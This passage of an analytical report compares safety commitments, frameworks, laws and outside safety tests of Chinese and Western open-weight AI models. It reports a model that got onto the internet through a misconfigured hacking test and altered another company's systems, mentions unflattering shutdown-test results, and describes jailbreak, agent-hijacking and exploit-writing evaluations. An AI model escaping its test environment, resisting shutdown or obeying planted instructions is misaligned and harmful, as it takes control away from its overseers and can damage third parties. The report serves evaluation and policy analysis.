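On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the number of signatories to 20. The news service MLex (2025) identified the new companies as NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The evaluation organisation METR keeps a public list of the companies' published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it included frameworks from 12 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published none: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In December 2025, METR still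 listed the same six as having no published framework.

None of the three Chinese signatories had kept the central promise, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the six from elsewhere. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only days before the deadline, which excuses them for missing it but not for publishing nothing in the following ten months. NVIDIA signed on the same day and had a framework on METR's list by March. Mistral also failed to keep the promise, so the problem isn't confined to China. Three companies are too few to show how other Chinese developers would have behaved.

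Z.ai still had not published a framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The table shows what each main open-weight developer has signed and published.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry pledge | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | Signed | None as of July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed | None as of December 2025 |
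| DeepSeek | Not among the 20 | Signed | Summary published December 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not among the 20 | Signed | None as of July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not among the 20 | Not among the first signatories | Not on METR's December 2025 list |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon | Signed May 2024 | Not applicable | Published |
| NVIDIA | Signed February 2025 | Not applicable | Published |

Whether a Chinese company signed a safety pledge has been a poor guide to what it later published. DeepSeek never joined the Seoul commitments but has published a risk policy. Z.ai joined at the start and two years later had published nothing to meet them. Moonshot appears on neither list of signatories, yet it published the results of its exploit-writing test on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

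### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Singer thinks the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, because the two are similar and sometimes use identical wording. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) can be compared with the Seoul text by subject.

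| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence for crossing them |
| Stopping a release | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below a threshold | No such promise |
| Testing | Red-teaming inside and outside the company for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before a model's release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
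| Public information | The framework, how the company applies it, and each model's abilities and limits | Safety measures, each model's abilities and limits, and its potential risks |
| Open releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Protection of training data from tampering, encryption of user data, and regular tests of infrastructure |
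| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialist team |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None |

The Chinese signatories promised more on data security than the Seoul signatories did. They also acknowledged that open releases need their own precautions, but did not say which ones. Their testing promise specifies when to test but is vague about what to test for. A company could keep it by checking that a model gives sound medical and legal answers, without testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

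Most importantly, the Chinese pledge includes no promise to withhold a model, so a company can keep every promise in it and still publish a model that it knows to be dangerous. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

The pledge may carry more weight than a voluntary promise would elsewhere, because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance. According to Singer, recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. There is little sign so far that the pledge has changed what companies publish. The signatories promised to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or similar means,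 but most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted had no safety disclosure. Many of those releases, however, came before the pledge.

### When Meta's framework would stop a release

A safety framework constrains a developer only if some result would make the developer withhold a model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is a good one to examine because Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models when it wrote the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve frameworks, including Meta's.

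Meta started from catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, including a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network and the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little skill. Staff describe threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then judge how much the model would contribute.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development and limits access to a small number of experts |
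| High | Gives significant help with a threat scenario without enabling it | Withholds the model and tries to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | Gives no significant help | Can release the model with suitable safeguards |

Senior Meta executives decide a model's risk category after hearing from internal and outside researchers. No test score determines the category automatically, because Meta did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough for that. The executives, who have a commercial interest in the release, therefore have considerable room for judgement.

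If Meta hosts a model that gives significant help with breaking into networks, filters and account bans might bring the risk down to moderate. Meta can't apply either to a downloaded copy, so for open weights a High rating should mean removing the ability or keeping the weights private.

Much also depends on how Meta interprets "uniquely". If another company has already published a model that can carry out the same attack, Meta's executives could reasonably argue that their own doesn't uniquely enable it.

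OpenAI made a similar allowance explicit when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the categories OpenAI tracks under the framework. These changes weakened the earlier commitments, although the duty to announce any adjustment would let outsiders object.

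Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection against theft of a model's weights as its capabilities become more dangerous. Publishing the weights would make that protection pointless, so the framework implies a limit on open releases, although it mainly covers models that Google keeps closed.

### What DeepSeek has committed itself to

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy addresses open weights more directly than these Western frameworks do. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy's tiers don't depend on a model's overall ranking, so a model that is mediocre overall but matches the best closed models at hacking would face the strictest conditions.

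For each risk, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that for models in the middle tier, L2, DeepSeek will favour safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing in stages.

The comparison with existing models has the same weakness as Meta's "uniquely". In Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash completed 85.7% of the tasks. If that were the strongest open-weight result, a new DeepSeek model that completed 80% would fall into the lowest tier for hacking and would not need the ethics committee's approval, although it could still do a great deal of damage. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this problem. 程 reports that its risk estimates must record both the marginal and the cumulative risk a release adds, but the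 policy sets no fixed limit on cumulative risk.

DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release. According to 程, each card will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results (including those of outside tests) and give the reasons for release. This would be a large improvement on R1, whose safety results came out eight months late. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of how far a top-tier model is from its red lines, so readers would learn that the experts considered the margin sufficient but perhaps not how wide it was.

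DeepSeek requires its model evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. It also commissioned Concordia AI's outside assessment of V4-Pro, which appeared in November and included the unflattering results on shutdown. Both steps are encouraging, but 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has the same incentives here as the American companies, and nobody outside the company can force it to follow the policy.

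### What the laws add

Laws can compel developers. Three laws matter most for open-weight developers outside China. China's filing rules apply to public services, not to published weights.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main safety duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
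| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish and follow a framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with the heaviest duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

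SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, so a large developer must publish its report by the time it publishes the weights. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework. California's attorney general can now enforce safety commitments that Meta could previously have dropped quietly.

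But the company still writes the framework. It can loosen its thresholds as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

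The EU exempts developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documentation that others owe to regulators and customers. Amazon's licence for Ergo probably doesn't qualify, because larger companies need a separate contract to offer the model to others. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find, whatever the licence.

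Developers can follow a code of practice to meet these duties. According to the European Union (2025), the code's safety chapter sets out state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks. Signatories of that chapter must adopt a safety framework, as in the Seoul commitments, and send it to the EU's AI Office with a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This arrangement somewhat resembles China's filing system, in which the regulator sees more than the public does, although the European reports cover severe risks, which the Chinese tests mostly do not. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but must still comply with the law.

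### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. Whether the laws cover a Chinese developer depends largely on its computing power and revenue.

DeepSeek's V3 is a capable model that falls below the computing thresholds. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters used per token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models may have used far more, but their developers rarely publish enough to calculate it. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, while SB 53 has no such alternative.

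SB 53's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba earns far more than that, but Z.ai's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan ($43 million), so it would have had to grow more than tenfold to reach the threshold. The threshold spares start-ups paperwork they may struggle to afford, but it suits open-weight models badly. A small company can release a model as dangerous as a large one's, and if the weights are open, the model can reach millions of people without the company having the computers to serve them.

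A developer can also try to avoid European law through its licence. Tencent has excluded the EU from the licences for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model. That company may know much less than Tencent about the model's training and testing.

Collecting a fine from a start-up with no European office would be hard. Regulators have more influence over the companies that distribute and host the models, and over developers such as Alibaba that sell cloud services abroad. A Chinese developer that wants European banks or manufacturers as customers also has a reason to comply, because those customers will answer to the same regulators.

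### The American review that leaves out open models

The US federal government reviews advanced models for safety, but the review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes the review as secretive and voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or other measures. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has examined Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, but testing weights that are already public cannot prevent their release.

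MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had proposed restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones. MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners' opposition to a ban, but thinks they won more than they needed to prevent one. Opposing a general ban on open models is compatible with reviewing each model for severe risks.

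Meta's models are an example of this inconsistency. An outside testing company misconfigured the environment for a hacking test, which let the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. According to MacCarthy, the decision to publish would exempt the newer model from the review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something similar happened.

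Opponents of a review argue that users can strip out whatever safeguards it demands. The better answer to this objection is that a review could test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their answers. This comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account, and the copy may be less capable than the original.

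A review has force only if the government can act on a bad result. MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail, with the ban enforced through Hugging Face and the American cloud companies. That would keep most businesses away from a banned model and make it harder for casual misusers to find. It would do less to stop a capable criminal group, which could get a copy from a foreign website and run it on its own machines. MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to enforce against offshore servers and sees cooperation with China as the remedy. He also proposes requiring both Chinese and American models to pass the review before they can enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit their models before publishing the weights.

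## How the models behave when outsiders test them

Outsiders can test a model whether or not its developer has signed a pledge or published a framework. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports one of the most detailed tests of a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, completed it on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. Z.ai had reported no results of its own to compare with CAISI's on hacking ability, refusals or resistance to hijacking.

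### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, ranging from planning an attack to sabotage, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail separately from refusals because a jailbroken model can agree to help and then write something too vague to use.

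By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and asks for the most powerful exploit it can build. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and counted how many the model sent before it refused or a filter cut it off. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose.

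How much that matters depends on how well the model can exploit software flaws. Across all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models without their usual filters to measure what they could do. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would meet little resistance but would get much less capable help than from an unfiltered Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public.

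CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions, which it keeps private. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the test, but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that invented a laboratory procedure could therefore score as badly as one that described a real one.

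GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking. CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones. The automated search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

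The hijacking result matters more than the hacking refusals for a business that lets an agent read its customers' emails, because the attacker can't modify the business's copy of the model. Z.ai had published nothing about hijacking, but for this model that did not indicate poor security.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals

GLM-5.2 never refused the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. The hacking result is consistent with CAISI's because the two tested different things. CAISI made 30 malicious requests, whereas SaferAI was also measuring ability, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web. Tests of ability usually pose a technical problem without mentioning a crime. ExploitBench does this too, and GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks either.

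CAISI's two hacking tests also differed in form. The 30 requests each called for a single reply, while ExploitBench made the model work as an agent, using tools over many steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on an open-source model family, provides evidence that GLM-5.2 does not just refuse in conversation and comply as an agent. K2-Horizon's developers gave four models the same 194 malicious requests to carry out as agents. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of them, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon 58.2%. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on whether the model is working as an agent. The developers had an interest in how their own model compared, but it came last, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the ranking.

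GLM-5.2 wrongly refused only one of 57 harmless tasks in that test. It did less well when the malicious instructions were in material the agent read, fully refusing in 22.5% of 40 tasks, though this was still the highest rate of the four. That is less consistent with CAISI's hijacking result, but the two measures differ because an agent can ignore a planted instruction and continue its work without refusing.

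The biology results are harder to reconcile because GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's questions but none of SaferAI's tasks. SaferAI's tasks had plausible peaceful uses, and CAISI may have chosen more alarming questions. Nobody outside CAISI can check this while its questions stay private.

GLM-5.2's refusals are therefore most useful against people who reveal their intentions. The model will probably refuse to help someone rob a named company, but it may not refuse if the same work is presented as a technical exercise. Similarly, in July 2026, safeguards barely hindered hacking tests that AISI, the British institute, ran on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a compiled program functioned, but AISI got past these refusals easily.

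American open-weight models can behave the same way. For example, gpt-oss refused none of OpenAI's hacking tasks. But a model trained to refuse all hacking tasks would also hinder legitimate security teams, as Hugging Face found when its systems were broken into.

### Country and openness change together

CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions, which weakens any conclusion about the two countries. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding any system-level safeguards, as a company might on its own machines. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the same filters that the public gets. These choices are reasonable because they match how people are likely to use each model, but they mean that only the American results include the effect of company filters on top of the models' own refusals.

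CAISI's safeguard tests compared closed American models with open Chinese ones. If GLM-5.2 answers a biology question that Claude does not, Z.ai may have trained its model less carefully, or Anthropic's filter may have blocked an answer that Claude would otherwise have given. CAISI's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Filters can make a big difference, as they did in Concordia AI's shutdown tests on a DeepSeek model.

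CAISI ran its ability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters. It could also have sent those versions the 30 malicious requests and the biology questions, then compared the results with those from the filtered versions to see how much the filters contributed. Adding gpt-oss, which CAISI had tested the year before, would have allowed it to compare an open American model with an open Chinese one.

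The table shows which combinations of country and openness CAISI's July 2026 safeguard tests covered, and which models other testers have used for the combinations they missed.

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | None in CAISI's tests; others have tested ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 |
| **Western** | None in CAISI's tests; others have tested gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 | CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 |

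CAISI's comparison is still useful to a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude. It is much less useful for judging whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than Western ones, because that requires comparing open-weight models from both groups in the same test.

### An American open-weight model between two Chinese ones

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the closest to such a comparison among 2026 models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the firm Superagent to test the three open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.8, in English only. Superagent first used published tests of whether the models refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, resist planted instructions, protect secrets, and stay faithful to source material. It averaged the results into a score out of 100, where higher is safer.

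Superagent then had an AI agent invent attacks, try them and adapt when they failed. The agent always ran on GLM-5.2 so that all four models faced an equally strong attacker. Superagent counted an attack only if it worked again on a second run and passed two further reviews.

| Model | Origin and access | Published tests | Adaptive attacks | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
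| Kimi K2.6 | Chinese, open | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | American, open | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

On the published tests, Kimi and Nemotron scored almost as well as Claude. Under adaptive attack, the scores of all three open-weight models fell by 35 to 44 points, while Claude's fell by five. NVIDIA's Nemotron scored between the two Chinese models in both cases. Under attack, it scored 40 points below Claude but much closer to both Chinese models, so whether a model was open or closed was a better guide to its performance than its country of origin.

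These numbers are rough. Each of the five adaptive scores is based on about a dozen attacks per model, so one more success would change it by roughly eight points. The agent also chose different attacks for each model. The difference between Kimi and Nemotron is too small to rank them. The study included only one closed model, so its lead may reflect Anthropic's work more than a general advantage of closed models.

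The models also had different weaknesses. Nemotron followed planted instructions in 11 of 12 attacks, more than Kimi or DeepSeek did, although it had scored above 99 on published tests of the same problem. But it resisted 10 of 12 jailbreaks, while DeepSeek resisted three. A company building an email agent might therefore choose a different model from one running a public chatbot.

Part of the drop occurred because Superagent also graded the models' written reasoning in the adaptive tests. It counted a failure if forbidden material appeared there, even when the final answer was a refusal. This matters only where users or attackers can see the reasoning, which some services return with the answer. OpenAI advises companies that host gpt-oss not to show users its unfiltered reasoning, so a test this strict might lower gpt-oss's score too.

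Ubicloud suggests, as an interpretation rather than a result, that Claude's advantage comes mostly from the filters around it. It cites Anthropic's finding that a set of filters cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Superagent's scoring rules make this explanation less certain, because they gave no credit to any model when the provider blocked a prompt before the model saw it. Much of the lead must therefore come from Claude's training or from filters on its answers.

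The companies behind the study may also benefit from its conclusion, which recommends adding a filter built for each model and proposes purpose-built filters as a next step. Superagent used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, to help run the study and write it up. None of this explains why an American open-weight model ranked between two Chinese ones, the study's most relevant result for comparing the countries.

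### gpt-oss against Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1

Tests of the 2025 models offer stronger evidence of a difference between open-weight developers. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the same public sets of requests in *Beyond Static Alignment*. The researchers work in Beijing for Qiyuan Tech, part of the Chinese security company 360, and included these models for comparison with their own safety-training method.

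An answer counted as safe if at least two of three guard models classified it as safe. One guard model came from OpenAI and another from Alibaba, so the results are less likely to reflect a single developer's idea of safety. Four of the five request sets are in English. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for each set, with S-Eval split into plain requests and attacks.

| Request set | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
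|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval, plain | 97.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 |
| S-Eval, attacks | 92.2 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.3 | 77.7 | 66.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 99.3 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| **Average** | **97.6** | **74.7** | **75.9** |

The three models barely differed on StrongREJECT, which consists of undisguised harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised, gpt-oss answered safely almost every time and the two Chinese models about half the time.

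OpenAI trained its model to refuse disguised requests far more reliably than Alibaba or DeepSeek did. All three developers published their models' weights, so openness can't explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that the developer with the fullest safety documentation in 2025 also released the model with the strongest refusals, at least among these three. The models have since been replaced, and later results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 suggest that some Chinese developers have improved.

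Si and colleagues think OpenAI's gpt-oss achieves its safety partly by refusing too broadly. An older Alibaba model and gpt-oss-120b itself rated answers for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.20, while DeepSeek and Qwen3 both averaged 0.48. But most of the requests were harmful, so a model that correctly refused them would be rated unhelpful. The researchers also calculated a combined score by averaging the helpfulness ratings after making those for unsafe answers negative. gpt-oss scored highest at 0.154, compared with 0.047 for DeepSeek and 0.034 for Qwen3, even though this measure gives little credit for unhelpful refusals.

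The researchers also trained a safer version of a Chinese model, which complicates the comparison between countries. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B originally gave safe answers 70.8% of the time. After further training on about 573,000 examples, many of them built from the model's own responses, that share rose to 95.9%, close to gpt-oss, but the model's helpfulness score roughly halved. A weak result for a Chinese open-weight model can therefore reflect how its developer chose to train it. A company that downloads the model can make it safer with more training, though a small business may lack the money and expertise.

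Results for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick suggest that gpt-oss may not be typical of Western open models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores from Stanford University's safety tests as of November 2025. Llama averaged 0.91 out of 1 and DeepSeek's R1 averaged 0.87. Nearly all of the difference came from HarmBench, where Llama scored 0.66 and R1 scored 0.47. The two models were within 0.02 of each other on three of the other four tests, and R1 scored higher on the fourth, which measures social bias (0.97 to 0.93).

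Closed models' scores on HarmBench varied just as widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40, below R1. Meta's open model did about as well as Google's closed one. Si and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright questions, so their scores are not directly comparable with Stanford's, but a Western open-weight model scored higher than DeepSeek in both sets of results.

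### CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) summarises a comparison by CAISI, which is part of the US agency NIST, of three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.

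The figure of 12 refers to hijacking, not to answering harmful requests. NIST reported that R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

This report could have been more useful than the 2026 one for comparing open-weight models because it includes gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives only combined figures for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the individual American models between 5% and 12% under jailbreaks and DeepSeek's between 95% and 100%, slightly above NIST's figure for DeepSeek. If gpt-oss was in that test, it answered at most 12% of the requests. The difference from DeepSeek would then be far too large for closed models' filters to explain, which would agree with the results from Beijing.

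The American average includes at least two closed models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, and it isn't clear how much their filters improved it. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but that can't be true of these two, whose weights are not public.

The US government also had a political interest in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates" and to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This interest is a reason to look closely at which models CAISI chose for comparison, but a weaker reason to dismiss its measurements, because less than a year later CAISI's testers reported that a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, had resisted every public hijacking attack they tried. That result also shows that DeepSeek's results in 2025 were not a reliable guide to Chinese models in general.

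### How capable Kimi K3 was without filters

The British and American institutes jointly measured how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 is at cyberattacks, which affects how dangerous it is for the model to help with them. They published their first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). That was early enough for Moonshot to consider them, whereas CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came too late for its developer to do so. The institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

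The institutes tested the American models with their filters off for this comparison, so the results are a fairer measure of what the models can do, but they don't show how often the public versions would help. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome in the test. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

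GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment earlier that month, three points lower than in the joint test. A difference of that size between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, with 32 steps in a full attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is not reassuring, because someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying.

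The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three newer networks with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level in AISI's tests. Five months earlier, a Moonshot model had only occasionally broken into a weakly protected network.

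These tests support concern about the most capable Chinese open-weight models. They don't show that a Western developer would handle an equally capable open model better, because the institutes compared Moonshot only with other Chinese developers and closed American models. The comparison included neither Amazon's Ergo nor Meta's Muse Spark Open.

### Chinese evaluations and the effect of language

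Researchers in China have also tested both countries' models, and the Chinese ones did not do especially well. Ma, Wang and colleagues compared five language models in 2026 in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*. Fudan University in Shanghai led the work, with contributors from an Australian and an American university. On ordinary safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest share of safe answers at 91.59%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%.

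The models differed much more when tested with jailbreaks. In the worst case, GPT-5.2 answered safely 82% of the time, compared with 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. All three models are closed, and Grok's result shows that neither being closed nor coming from an American developer guarantees strong safeguards. In one test that added images to the attacks, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL scored about 60%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

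Chinese models also do better than American ones on some tests. In *ELBench* (2026), which tests models for use in education, the Chinese models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, and the American models refused 39.5% to 50.4%. The requests covered both harms recognised everywhere and harms specific to a region, so local rules may explain part of the difference. All the models answered nearly every harmless question, so the Chinese models' higher refusal rates did not come from refusing everything.

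The order changed when testers tried to manipulate the models. GPT-5.4 handled every adversarial task safely and Claude handled 90.2%, while several Chinese models managed between 40% and 70%. A Chinese developer could therefore accurately claim a higher refusal rate, and an American developer stronger resistance to manipulation. The refusal rate might matter more for a school, since most pupils ask directly. A public chatbot that attracts people trying to bypass its safeguards also needs to resist manipulation.

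Chinese developers' models also differ in how often they give unsafe answers when tested in Chinese. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four of these models on more than 9,000 questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers 11.06% of the time, MiniMax-M2.5 12.91% and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 28.43%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was also well above those of Qwen and MiniMax. Kimi gave answers that were both unsafe and easy to act on in 18.55% of cases, more than four times Qwen's rate.

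How often the models refused did not explain their ranking. A model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing, for instance by explaining the risks and suggesting where to get help. It can also often refuse harmless questions yet answer some dangerous ones, so a company interpreting a refusal rate needs to know how many refusals were justified.

Tests in languages with less training material can expose weaknesses that English or Chinese tests would miss. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports results in seven languages for ten models that could use tools. When the models answered harmful requests without calling a tool, 2% of their responses were harmful overall. The rate was 24.5% for Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful responses of this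 kind in any of the seven languages.

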